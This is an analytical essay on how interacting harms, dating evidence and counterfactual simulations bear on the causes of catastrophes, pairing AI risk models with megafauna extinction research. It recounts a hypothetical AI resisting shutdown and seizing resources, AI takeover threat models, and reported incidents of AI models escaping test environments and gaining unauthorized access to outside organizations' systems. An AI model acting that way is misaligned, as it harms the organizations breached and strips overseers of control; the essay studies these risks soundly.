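Bales considers seven kinds of harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Bales mentions a few ways one harm can feed another, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to build a weapon that AI helped design. But the main argument is that, more generally, some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. The response to one harm can use up the money and staff needed for another, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can buy protection have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

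Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could lead people to hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP. Or AI systems could seize control from a society too weakened to stop them.

CATASTROPHE is a weaker claim than it first appears. It requires the combined harm to be large enough, but not that the interaction made the difference. If an AI-designed weapon could destroy civilization by itself, all three claims might be true even though the catastrophe would have happened without the interaction. Bales acknowledges this in a footnote, but concentrates on cases where the interaction matters a great deal.

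### Which dangers would exist without AI?

"Interaction" can refer to two situations that are easy to confuse. AI may act together with a stressor that would exist without it, such as a natural virus or a rivalry between nuclear powers. Or one effect of AI may worsen another.

| Model | AI effects that worsen one another | Stressors that would exist without AI | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
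| Graph of risk factors (2022) | An AI arms race leads developers to neglect safety | Nuclear rivalry, pandemics, climate change | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential |
| Four-part framework (2025) | Social and economic disruption, mentioned briefly | Biological and nuclear dangers, among many others | Roughly, the death of 10% of humanity |
| Accumulative risk (2024) | Nearly all of the MISTER scenario | Unspecified "external events" | Extinction or unrecoverable decline |
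| Polycrisis (2025) | Seven harms that weaken society's response | Pandemics and nuclear war, in a footnote | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential |

How much of the harm is attributable to AI depends on whether AI also caused the other danger. Suppose that unemployment caused by AI would kill 10 people by itself, AI disinformation would kill 20, and the two together kill 100. All 100 deaths are attributable to AI because none would have happened without it, so the extra 70 don't need to be divided between the two dangers. If the unemployment instead came from a recession unrelated to AI, removing AI would save 90 people and removing the recession would save 80, so both causes would have large attributable fractions.

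Few real harms are caused by AI alone. Bales illustrates the cost of cyberattacks with WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million in 2017 and did not depend on AI. An analyst who listed every future cyberattack as an AI harm would be wrongly assuming that none would happen without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that cyber incidents, misinformation, economic shocks and military errors all occur without advanced AI, so the analyst has to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale, speed or controllability.

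### Spreading failures and common causes

Sienicki and Sienicki call their approach a failure-mode analysis. They trace how things could go wrong and ask which safeguards might stop the process at each point. The standard engineering method of that name scores each failure for likelihood and ease of detection, but theirs does not.

Threat models separate two reasons why several services might fail together. Suppose a hospital and a water utility both shut down on the same morning. A flaw in an AI model they both relied on may have disabled both, which is a common cause. Or the water supply may have failed first and forced the hospital to close, which is propagation. The two cases might look alike in news reports, but using different AI models would help in the first and a reserve water tank would help in the second. Both mechanisms can operate in the same crisis, so an investigator who finds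 that two failures coincided still has to show whether one led to the other.

A threat model can divide the route to an existential catastrophe into five steps: a hazard involving AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, research on accidents and power networks supports the claim that failures can spread, but it does not show that humanity could never recover.

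The MISTER scenario is weakest at that last step. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. Covid is good evidence that harm can spread around the world but poor evidence of permanent collapse, because economies and supply chains kept going and largely recovered.

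Sienicki and Sienicki express the distinction between catastrophe and permanent loss in a formula:

probability of an existential outcome = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if the catastrophe happens. The formula's last term covers routes with no sudden disaster, such as a slow and irreversible loss of human control. Q is misleading by itself. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and humanity recovers in 90 of them, so Q is 90%. A new safeguard prevents 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones. Humanity recovers from 40 of the remaining 48, so Q falls to 83% even though the world is safer.

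### How large are the interactions?

None of these models includes an estimate of how large an interaction is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave numerical estimates to future work and warn that the numbers would be speculative. Kasirzadeh's figures come from an imagined future scenario. Bales defines INTERACTION in numerical terms but supports it by describing mechanisms rather than measuring them. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the difficulty is fundamental, because nobody knows the full set of possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

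Sienicki and Sienicki at least write down where the numbers would go:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Each z is a factor, such as how much access an AI system has or how weak the safeguards are. Each bᵢ is the weight of one factor, each bᵢⱼ is the interaction between a pair, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If the score were a probability, an interaction coefficient of about 0.78 would reproduce the invented risks for AI and war. With a coefficient of zero, the joint risk would be 5.9%, still above the 4% expected if the two effects simply added. A planner might therefore wrongly take "no interaction" in this formula to mean that the risks add.

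Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for the coefficients in their formula and say they have not calibrated it. In their October 2026 analysis, they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on AI capabilities and safeguards but take no estimate of an interaction from it.

It is also uncertain whether AI raises or lowers the overall danger. A frightening AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse ones, and AI might make governments more capable. Bales deliberately sets aside most of the interactions that would reduce harm, along with benefits of AI such as better defenses against hackers, because the aim is to understand how things could go badly wrong. NASA's engineers likewise study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will.

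That is a reasonable way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but it can't show whether AI raises the total risk. If interacting harms added 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and AI's help in detecting outbreaks removed 4, the polycrisis model could describe a real danger even though AI had lowered the overall risk. Bales accepts that a full evaluation would have to consider whether the benefits prevent the harms, and argues only that the bad case is plausible enough to explore.

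### Could such a model be wrong?

A critic could object that a model with enough interacting causes will fit any outcome. Bales's seven harms form 21 pairs. If the harms in each pair can amplify each other, dampen each other or do neither, there are more than 10 billion possible combinations. After a catastrophe, someone could probably find one that matched what happened.

In Bales's argument for INTERACTION, AI weakens governments, but in the argument about extreme power, it gives them unprecedented control over their citizens. Bales reconciles the two by suggesting that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or first weaken a state and so make an authoritarian coup easier. Both suggestions are plausible, but if the model fits both a failed state and an all-powerful one, neither outcome is evidence for it.

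A closely related objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and that a simple story such as a single runaway AI leaves out how AI affects a connected world. Researchers could monitor how disruptions build up, look for early warnings that a system is near a critical threshold, and test the model in simulations. These methods answer the complaint that the model is impractical better than the complaint that it can fit anything. A threshold can provide evidence against the model only if someone states it in advance, and Kasirzadeh leaves that to other work.

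Sienicki and Sienicki's stronger reply is to test the steps separately. Researchers can estimate how often operators detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, how often intervention succeeds once they do, and how often essential services recover after a specified disruption. These estimates could prove a particular threat model wrong. If hospitals reliably kept working through simulated blackouts and cyberattacks, a scenario that depended on their collapse would lose support. To test the interaction itself, researchers would also have to compare the effects of each disruption alone with the effects of both together. Success in a local exercise may not carry over to a worldwide crisis.

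### If AI needed no other stressor

On the opposing view, sufficiently capable misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe even without a war, a pandemic or a weakened society. Kasirzadeh traces the usual argument for this view to two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI system could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

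In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers and factories to make paperclips, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. More computing power makes it more capable, which helps it acquire still more. A predator's numbers fall when it runs out of prey, but in this story nothing similar limits the AI before it has eliminated humanity.

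Even this AI would depend on other conditions. In Kasirzadeh's account, it spreads its influence through connected infrastructure, so the connections are also part of the cause. They are always present, like the oxygen in a house fire. To say that AI needs no other stressor means that these other conditions are ordinary features of the modern world. In the table for AI and war, the risk with AI would then be as high in peacetime as in wartime, so ruling out war would not reduce it.

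The argument depends on strong assumptions about AI. Bales notes that skeptics doubt AI will be both so eager for power and so capable of taking it, and that people with their own AI tools might resist. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the assumption that only a superintelligence could be dangerous. They say a system with narrower abilities might do serious harm if many essential services relied on it, but that this does not show it could cause an existential catastrophe.

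The two views can also be combined. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in a society already in polycrisis, because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would be less able to recognize the danger or agree on a response. An AI that would fail against today's institutions might succeed against weaker ones, so whether AI is sufficient for a takeover also depends on the condition of society.

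The difference matters a great deal for prevention. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe by itself, the priority is to stop anyone from building or releasing it. Kasirzadeh compares the necessary measures to those against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and a coordinated emergency response. Better hospitals and calmer politics would do little against such a system unless they helped people control it.

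If a catastrophe requires several causes, people can intervene in more places. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system. Bales would focus on preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to deal with problems. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend backups for critical infrastructure and more varied ways to respond to a crisis, both of which would help whether or not AI was involved.

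Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of advanced AI with distributed monitoring, because decisive and accumulative risks call for different measures. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a measure that would help with both kinds of risk, which is to limit what AI systems can access and do without authorization. If a system has no access to the power grid, a misaligned AI would have more difficulty seizing control of the grid, and an ordinary error in that system is less likely to black out a city during a heatwave.

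## What can the dates of events show about their causes?

A cause must come before its effect, so dates can rule out a suspected cause. If the last mammoth in North America died before the first people arrived, people did not kill off the mammoths there. If people arrived first, they could have done it, but the order alone does not show that they did, because many other things happened before the mammoths died. Similarly, an AI system that attackers first used after a blackout cannot have helped them cause it.

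The answer also depends on which effect one dates. If a population was already shrinking when people arrived, something else must have started the decline, but people could still have triggered the extinction.

### First and last traces

Researchers almost never know exactly when a newcomer arrived or a species died out. They have a first appearance date, the oldest dated trace of the newcomer, and a last appearance date, the youngest dated remains of the extinct species. They are unlikely to find traces of the very first people in North America or the bones of the very last mammoth, so the first appearance date is usually too late and the last appearance date too early. Both errors make the time that people and animals coexisted look shorter than it was. If the errors are large enough, the animals seem to have died out before people arrived.

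The error at the end of a species' record causes the Signor–Lipps effect, in which a sudden extinction looks gradual. Suppose ten species die out in the same year. The youngest known fossil might be 50 years older than the extinction for a common species and 2,000 years older for a rare one, so the species appear to have died out one by one. The reverse problem, in which the earliest known trace of a species is younger than its true origin or arrival, is called the Jaanusson effect or the Sppil–Rongis effect (Signor–Lipps with each name spelled backward). Either error can be large. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* notes that DNA preserved in sediment suggests mammoths lived on long after the date of their youngest known bones.

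### A simulated extinction

Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, estimated how large the two errors would be if hunters had wiped out a single prey species. The simulation moves forward one year at a time, using one equation for people and one for prey:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₕHₜ(1 − Hₜ/Kₕ)

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + rₐAₜ(1 − Aₜ/Kₐ) − hHₜ

H is the number of people and A is the number of prey animals in year t. Each r is a maximum yearly growth rate, and each K is a carrying capacity, the largest population the land can support. Growth slows as a population approaches its capacity. The last term subtracts the animals that people kill, where h is the yearly kills per person.

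In the main version, 100 people arrive 13,500 years ago in a land with 100,000 animals, each weighing about 700 kg, about as much as an extinct North American camel. The human population grows by up to 1% a year toward a limit of 10,000, and the prey population can grow by up to 14% a year. Each person kills three animals every four years (h = 0.75). Surovell assumes people switch to other food when the prey runs short, so they do not starve.

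The prey population declines slowly at first and then collapses. Under these settings it can replace at most 3,500 animals a year, while 10,000 people would kill 7,500. The yearly kill passes 3,500 about 450 years after people arrive, and the last animal dies in year 514.

Surovell then generated an archaeological record and a fossil record from the two populations, with older remains less likely to survive, and drew 30 dates at random from each. Over 1,000 runs, the median error was 58 years for the extinction and 486 years for the arrival. The median last date for the prey was 13,044 years ago, and the median first date for people was 13,014 years ago. Going by these medians, the hunters seem to arrive 30 years after their prey died out, although the two had lived side by side for five centuries. The records overlapped in only about 43% of the 30 runs that Surovell plotted individually.

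The errors differ so much because people are rarest just after they arrive, when they leave few sites, whereas the prey is still fairly common shortly before it collapses. With 500 dates from each record, the median error falls to less than 10 years for the extinction and 179 years for the arrival, which is small enough to reveal the overlap. If the human population grows faster, at 3.5% a year, the arrival error drops to 223 years, but the prey also dies out sooner, in only 170 years, so the typical false gap widens from 30 years to 100. When a cause acts faster, a shorter delay in the record is enough to reverse the apparent order of events.

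These results do not depend much on the exact settings. Surovell tried 10,000 random combinations, and 99.1% ended in extinction. The extinction error was consistently the smaller of the two errors.

Surovell's simulation assumes that hunters killed off the megafauna, so it can't prove that they did. It shows what the record would look like if they had, and so why a short gap between the last animals and the first people is only weak evidence that hunters weren't responsible. Surovell also compared the simulated record with real dates for six groups of animals, including New Zealand's moas and North America's mastodons. In all six, the number of dates peaks before the end, as the simulation predicts. But any sudden collapse might leave such a peak, whether hunters or a drought caused it. The real records also have a tail of younger dates that the simulation lacks. Contamination, which can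 make old bone look younger, probably explains part of this tail, but Eurasia's giant deer seem to have survived for more than 5,000 years after their peak. Surovell accepts that the deer's extinction may have had nothing to do with people.

Appeals to missing evidence also have limits. Even with only 30 dates, archaeologists should find at least one site from the first thousand years of settlement. Anyone who claims that people lived somewhere for several thousand years without leaving a trace has to explain why the population stayed so small.

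### Counting all the dates

Comparing first and last dates uses only the two ends of the record. Some researchers use the whole record, treating the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of how many animals or people were alive. They reason that a larger population leaves more bones, dung or hearths to date.

In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel collected 521 radiocarbon dates for North American megafauna and 938 for human activity. A radiocarbon date is a spread of possible years, so they added up the spreads to get a population curve for each of the best-dated species and one for people. They looked for when each species' population fell significantly below its earlier growth trend, and tested whether it declined as the human population grew.

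The Clovis culture, which made distinctive stone spear points and was the first to spread widely across North America, lasted from about 13,150 to 12,850 years ago. The Younger Dryas, an abrupt return to cold conditions, lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. Broughton and Weitzel attributed a loss to hunting if the final decline began in Clovis times and the animals became rarer as people became more numerous. If the decline began in the Younger Dryas, they attributed the loss to both hunting and climate when the animals became rarer as people became more numerous, and to climate alone when there was no such relationship.

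| Area | Hunting | Climate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | Mammoth, horse, saber-toothed cat | Mastodon, Shasta ground sloth | None |
| Southwest | None | Shasta ground sloth | Mammoth |
| Great Lakes | None | Mastodon, mammoth | None |

The mammoth appears in all three columns. That may be because different things killed mammoths in different places, but some of the verdicts could easily change. The verdict for horses is based on 25 dates, which place the start of their decline at 12,944 years ago. If the decline had started a century later, the verdict under the same rule would have been both causes instead of hunting. Broughton and Weitzel say that small samples make the exact timing less certain. They also had no dates for 18 of the 37 extinct genera.

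Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt reanalyzed the same data in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. They objected that a summed curve mixes the number of animals with the uncertainty of their dates. Two animals that each have a 25% chance of dating to a certain century raise the curve there as much as one animal with a 50% chance. They instead generated many sequences of counts consistent with the dates. Three successive periods might contain one, two and three dead animals in one sequence, and two, one and three in another. They tested each sequence against the human dates and a temperature record from Greenland ice, then combined the results.

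They found no relationship between the numbers of people and megafauna for any species or region. They found that the animals became rarer as temperatures fell, and they think the Younger Dryas played an important part. But their method tests for a steady relationship over thousands of years, and they acknowledge that people could have mattered in other ways. A small number of hunters might have killed the few largest species, which shaped the vegetation other animals depended on, or wiped out populations already in decline. In either case, the damage might not have grown with the human population.

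### Can the counts be trusted?

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues, including Surovell, argued in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka* (2022) that the data were too poor for this kind of analysis, whatever the statistical method. They estimated that 114 of the 442 "human" dates from the main study period, or about 26%, did not come from human activity. Some came from geological samples taken near archaeological sites. These errors were most common in the earliest part of the record, so they made people's arrival in North America look too early and their population too large.

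The animal dates had different problems. Bone decays, so older periods have fewer dates even if the animals were just as common then. Temperatures were also lower closer to the coldest part of the ice age. Two things that both change with time can look related even if neither affects the other, and Pelton and colleagues suspected that this explained the apparent link with climate. Four heavily studied sites also supplied a third of the animal dates from 20,000 to 10,000 years ago. One was the Rancho La Brea tar pits in Los Angeles, where the number of dates depends on when each pit was trapping animals.

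They still trusted the fall in the number of dates toward the present. No known process destroys young bones faster than old ones, so that fall should reflect a decline in the number of animals. They put the start of the decline at about 13,000 years ago, when evidence of people also becomes widespread.

Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied by removing every human date that Pelton and colleagues had questioned and limiting the analysis to 14,200 to 11,700 years ago. They got the same result as before. The link with climate still appeared even though more than half of that period falls in a warm phase, so temperatures did not get steadily colder further back in time. They also pointed out that no site supplied more than 6% of the mammoth dates after they had removed likely duplicates. They argued that the estimated start of the decline depends on the assumed rate of bone decay. Many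 radiocarbon dates are uncertain by centuries, and the Clovis period lasted only a few centuries, so it may be impossible to show convincingly that the start of the decline coincided with it.

The reply answers the complaint about heavily studied sites fairly well and makes a false link with climate less likely, but it gives less support to the finding about people. Removing the doubtful dates leaves 328 human dates from 104 sites, spread over a continent and more than a thousand years, and a real relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample. Stewart and colleagues agree that the data have serious limits and say their conclusion holds only for the data they examined. The dispute illustrates why failing to find a correlation does not establish that there was no effect.

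### Correcting the dates in Australia

Researchers can also try to correct for the missing evidence. In *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) used 659 dates for 16 genera of Australian megafauna, keeping only those that met strict standards of reliability. They used six statistical methods to estimate how long each group survived after its youngest known fossil. The basic idea is that the last animal could have died long after the youngest known fossil if the fossils are thousands of years apart, but probably not if they are close together.

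The uncorrected dates of the last fossils put the peak of the extinctions at 50,800 years ago. The correction moved it to 42,100 years ago. People arrived an estimated 55,600 years ago, so the corrected date gives about 13,500 years of overlap (range 7,300 to 19,000), where the uncorrected date would have given less than 5,000.

Saltré and colleagues then compared the timing of the extinctions with six measures of climate and found no relationship, even when they allowed for delayed effects. They concluded by elimination that people were probably the main cause, since they had no direct evidence of people interacting with the animals. The long overlap gave people plenty of time to cause the extinctions, but it is also evidence against a rapid slaughter across the whole continent.

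A continent-wide average can hide places where events happened in a different order. A later study, *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* (Saltré, Chadoeuf and colleagues, 2019), estimated that people and megafauna overlapped in about 81% of southeastern Australia. In the rest, including Tasmania, people arrived thousands of years after the local megafauna had gone. If those estimates are right, hunters can't have caused the losses there. Where the two overlapped, the spread of people and the availability of water together best explained the direction in which the losses spread.

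Researchers still disagree about when people first reached Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania when sea levels were lower. Gandini, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul*, describe one camp that favors 60,000 to 65,000 years ago and another that favors 47,000 to 51,000. Their own genetic evidence supports an arrival about 60,000 years ago. The earlier dates would give an overlap of about 18,000 to 23,000 years before the corrected extinction peak, and the later dates about 5,000 to 9,000. People came first on either view, so the order is more certain than the length of the overlap. The extinction dates could change too. Buckley, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, report that the dates for some species depend on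 only a few reliably identified and dated specimens. They are developing a way to identify more bones from their proteins.

### When did AI become involved?

In a catastrophe involving AI, the harm corresponds to the extinction, and the first use of AI corresponds to the arrival of people. The harm will often be easier to date than the first use of AI. Everyone in the blacked-out city knows when the lights went out, but the attackers may have been using an AI system for weeks before anyone noticed.

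The first documented use of AI shows only that a group had started using it by that date. Suppose that the blackout happened on July 20, the attackers had working code by July 5, and police traced an AI account to them whose first recorded use was on July 12. AI could still have helped write the code, because the group could have used somebody else's account in June, or run a freely available model on its own computer, where no AI company would have a record of it.

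The date when a kind of software first appeared can change when researchers find an older example. For malicious software that contains instructions for a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, the date moved back by almost two years. In August 2025 the security company ESET discovered PromptLock, which eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* describes as an academic demonstration. Soon afterward, researchers described MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model to write code for locking up a victim's files. It contained the address of an OpenAI service that the company had marked for retirement in early November 2023 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers inferred that someone had written MalTerminal before then, which probably makes it the earliest known example.

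This date is uncertain because a programmer could have copied an old address into newer code. There is also no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal in an attack, so the find indicates when such software existed, not when it first caused harm.

A developer's own records can also give too late a date for the first incident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another developer, Anthropic, then searched 141,006 test runs of its Claude models for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and that the earliest incidents occurred in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed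 the incidents.

The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Suppose a company had discovered in early August that someone broke into its network in January. It might reasonably have ruled out a Claude test run because the earliest known case was from April, but it could have been wrong.

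News reports may lag even further behind. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the intrusions took place in May, Google learned of them at the end of July, and the public heard about them only in September. A timeline based on the dates of press coverage would have placed the intrusions four months too late.

Sometimes the victim knows about the harm before anyone knows that AI was involved. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites public reports that OpenAI took about a week after its models escaped to realize that its own tests were responsible. By then, the affected organization had contacted the FBI.

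### Records that could settle the order

Several kinds of records would help investigators to put events in order, provided that somebody keeps them.

| Record | What it can date | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment dates, including internal tests and early access | When people could first have used a model | A public release date is too late for anyone who had earlier access |
| Usage logs with times, accounts and outputs | When someone used the model and what it produced | Companies may delete logs, and a privately run model may leave none |
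| Model versions | Which version was running at the time | A product can keep its name while the developer changes the model behind it |
| The victim's network and file records | When the intrusion and the damage began | Clocks may disagree, and intruders can alter file dates |

Anthropic's January incident shows why the first and third rows matter. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the kind of test Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Someone who knew only the release date would have concluded that the model was not yet available to do harm. Logs are the most informative of these records, but perhaps the easiest to lose unless someone has a legal duty to preserve them.

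With such records, investigators can place the attackers' first use of AI between the date they could first have had access to a suitable model and the date of their first documented use. If the attack code existed before the earlier date, investigators can rule that model out. If the code appeared after the later date, AI could have contributed. If it appeared between the two, they cannot tell whether the code or the use of AI came first. In the example, if a suitable model became available on March 1, the code of July 5 falls between that date and the first recorded use on July 12, so the investigators should say that they do not know the order.

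A statistical correction like the one for Australia would be hard to apply here because it needs a series of dated traces, and a single group of attackers may leave only one or two. It might work better for a class of incidents, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, if enough of them happened and investigators examined them consistently.

Counts of AI incidents need as much caution as counts of bones. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because people looked in more places, and the incident they added was the earliest of the four. If reports of AI-assisted attacks and of all cyberattacks rise in the same years, one reason may be that investigators are looking harder for both. Wrongly labeling ordinary attacks as AI-assisted would make the use of AI seem to start too early, just as the geological samples made people seem to arrive in North America too early. A lack of correlation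 would not rule out AI as a cause either, because one group using it once may be enough to black out a city.

Better evidence could still settle the order in a particular case. If police found a saved conversation from June in which an AI system wrote part of the attack code, they would know that AI came first. It would take tests or simulations without AI to find out whether the group needed its help.

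## What can simulations with one cause removed show?

Researchers can simulate the end of the ice age with a model in which people and climate both affect an animal population. They run the model with both causes, then again with one removed. The difference between the runs is an estimate of what that cause contributed. The estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions about how animals, people and climate affect one another.

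### A herd that survives either cause alone

Imagine a herd in a habitat that can hold 10,000 animals. It follows the same equation, known as logistic growth, as the prey in Surovell's simulation, but with a maximum of 10% a year. Each year the herd adds

rN(1 − N/K)

animals, where N is the size of the herd, r is 10% and K is 10,000. The herd adds the most animals when the habitat is half full. The number is then rK/4, or 250 a year. If hunters kill more than that every year, the herd will die out, however large it was to begin with.

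Suppose hunters kill 200 animals a year. The herd shrinks to about 7,200 animals, where it also adds 200 a year, and stays at that size. Now suppose a change in climate suddenly halves the habitat. Without hunters, the herd would settle at 5,000. But in the smaller habitat the herd can add at most 125 animals a year, so if the hunters go on killing 200, it dies out in the 54th year.

| Size at which the herd settles | Habitat for 10,000 | Habitat for 5,000 |
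|---|---|---|
| No hunting | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 kills a year | 7,200 | 0 |

Hunting alone reduces the herd by 2,800 animals, and climate change alone reduces it by 5,000. If these effects simply added up, 2,200 animals would survive both. None do, because climate change shrinks the habitat so much that hunters kill more animals than the herd can replace. Crossing this threshold creates the synergy and makes each cause a but-for cause of the extinction, since the herd would have survived if either had been absent.

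The two causes combine in this way only if hunters kill between 125 and 250 animals a year. If they kill fewer, the herd survives both causes. If they kill more, hunting alone causes the extinction, and climate change only makes it happen sooner.

The result also depends on how the hunters behave. Suppose they kill 2.8% of the herd each year instead of a fixed number. In the original habitat this comes to the same 200 animals, but the kill now shrinks with the herd, and about 3,600 animals survive in the smaller habitat. Someone who had watched the hunters only before the climate changed could not tell which rule they were following, and so could not predict whether the herd would survive.

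Real populations can have other thresholds. In *Modeling post-Pleistocene megafauna extinctions as complex social-ecological systems* (2024), Kopels and Ullah simulated individual animals and bands of hunters, loosely based on the case of an extinct South African buffalo. They found a threshold at the point where hunting interrupted the animals' breeding cycles. The effect was stronger where grass was patchy and highly seasonal.

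### Was hunting enough by itself?

Early computer models of overkill gave mixed results that depended on their assumptions. In *A Multispecies Overkill Simulation of the End-Pleistocene Megafaunal Mass Extinction* (2001), John Alroy produced a much more detailed model for North America, covering people and 41 species of large plant-eating mammals from 14,000 years ago. He took many of the inputs from published values and assumed that the human population grew slowly and that people hunted at random and put little effort into it. The simulation leaves out climate change.

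Alroy's simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species died out or survived. It also came close to the observed density of the human population, the amount of game people ate, and the length of time that people and the extinct species coexisted. The extinctions took about 1,000 years, and Alroy suggested in Gallessich (2001), *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*, that this was slow enough for the hunters not to realize what they were doing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Killed the Woolly Mammoth?* reports that the simulation produced a mass extinction however Alroy set the variables. Alroy concluded that the arrival of people had made a mass extinction unavoidable, according to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*.

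A passage from Alroy quoted by Nielsen (2013) shows that 30 of the 41 species died out. A forecast that every species would die out would therefore have been right 30 times, only two fewer than the simulation's 32. The matches with human density and diet are better evidence. Nielsen objects that the simulated human population grows too fast to be realistic, although Alroy describes its growth as slow.

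If the assumptions are right, hunting was sufficient for most of the extinctions. But a simulation without climate change can't show whether climate change mattered. Perhaps real hunters killed fewer animals than the simulated hunters did, and the climate made up the difference, as it did for the herd. Alroy himself explains the survival of moose, elk and bison partly by climate. They had wider ranges and could move into what is now Canada as the glaciers melted.

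### Mammoths with and without hunters

*Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* (Nogués-Bravo, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2008) matched 270 dated mammoth records from Eurasia to simulated temperature and rainfall to find the conditions mammoths lived in. It then mapped where those conditions existed at five dates. Between 42,000 and 6,000 years ago, the area with the best conditions shrank from 8.1 million to 0.8 million square kilometers.

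For four of the dates, they also calculated how many mammoths each person would have had to kill per year to wipe out the species:

kills per person = share of mammoths killed × mammoths per km² ÷ people per km²

An earlier simulation had suggested that a thriving mammoth population would die out if hunters killed more than 2.7% of it each year. With 4 mammoths per square kilometer, the most optimistic density Nogués-Bravo and colleagues considered, each person 6,000 years ago would have had to kill only about one mammoth every three years to reach that rate. Far fewer kills would have wiped out a sparser or struggling population. The researchers concluded that climate change had made mammoths vulnerable and that hunters then drove them to extinction.

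The formula supports only part of that conclusion. Habitat size cancels out of it because people and mammoths share the same area. The researchers also assumed that mammoths were equally dense at every date, so the required kill falls from about 1.6 mammoths per person 42,000 years ago to 0.37 only because the assumed human population becomes about four times as dense. The maps do show that there was room for far fewer mammoths, but the model doesn't simulate habitat loss and hunting acting on the same population over time, so it can't test whether the two had a synergistic effect.

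Mammoths survived an earlier warm period, 126,000 years ago, when they had even less prime habitat, only 0.3 million square kilometers (Sedwick 2008, *What Killed the Woolly Mammoth?*). Sedwick attributes the different outcome to human hunters. This is evidence that habitat loss was not enough by itself to cause the extinction, but the comparison is rough because it is only one case and Neanderthals, who lived alongside mammoths, may have hunted them then.

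Fordham, Brown and colleagues simulated both causes acting together in *Process-explicit models reveal pathway to extinction for woolly mammoth using pattern-oriented validation* (2022). Their model divides Eurasia into a grid and runs forward from 21,000 years ago in 25-year steps. In each cell, mammoths breed and spread to other cells, while hunting and unsuitable climate reduce their numbers. A separate model of human migration supplies the number of people.

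Nobody knows how fast mammoths bred or how many of them people killed. Fordham and colleagues therefore ran more than 90,000 versions of the model once each, every version with a different set of plausible values. They kept the 900 that came closest to the findings about real mammoths: the decline in their numbers known from ancient DNA, when and where they went extinct, and their presence at known fossil sites.

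They then set hunting to zero in those 900 versions. Mammoths became more numerous throughout, and persistence beyond 3,800 years ago, the estimated date of the real extinction, rose by 24%. Fordham and colleagues concluded that people had hastened the decline by up to 4,000 years in some regions. This is much better evidence about hunting than a simulation that leaves out climate change. But mammoths also outlived the real extinction date in some of the runs with hunters, so removing hunting only lowered the chance of extinction by that date.

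The comparison covers only two of the four combinations in the herd example, climate change with hunting and climate change without it. To measure the interaction, researchers would also need runs in a stable climate, with and without hunters. Those runs would be harder to design because warming helped people move north in the model. A researcher who removed the warming would have to decide whether people should still arrive. If they should not, the difference between the runs with and without warming would include the effect of the hunting that warming made possible.

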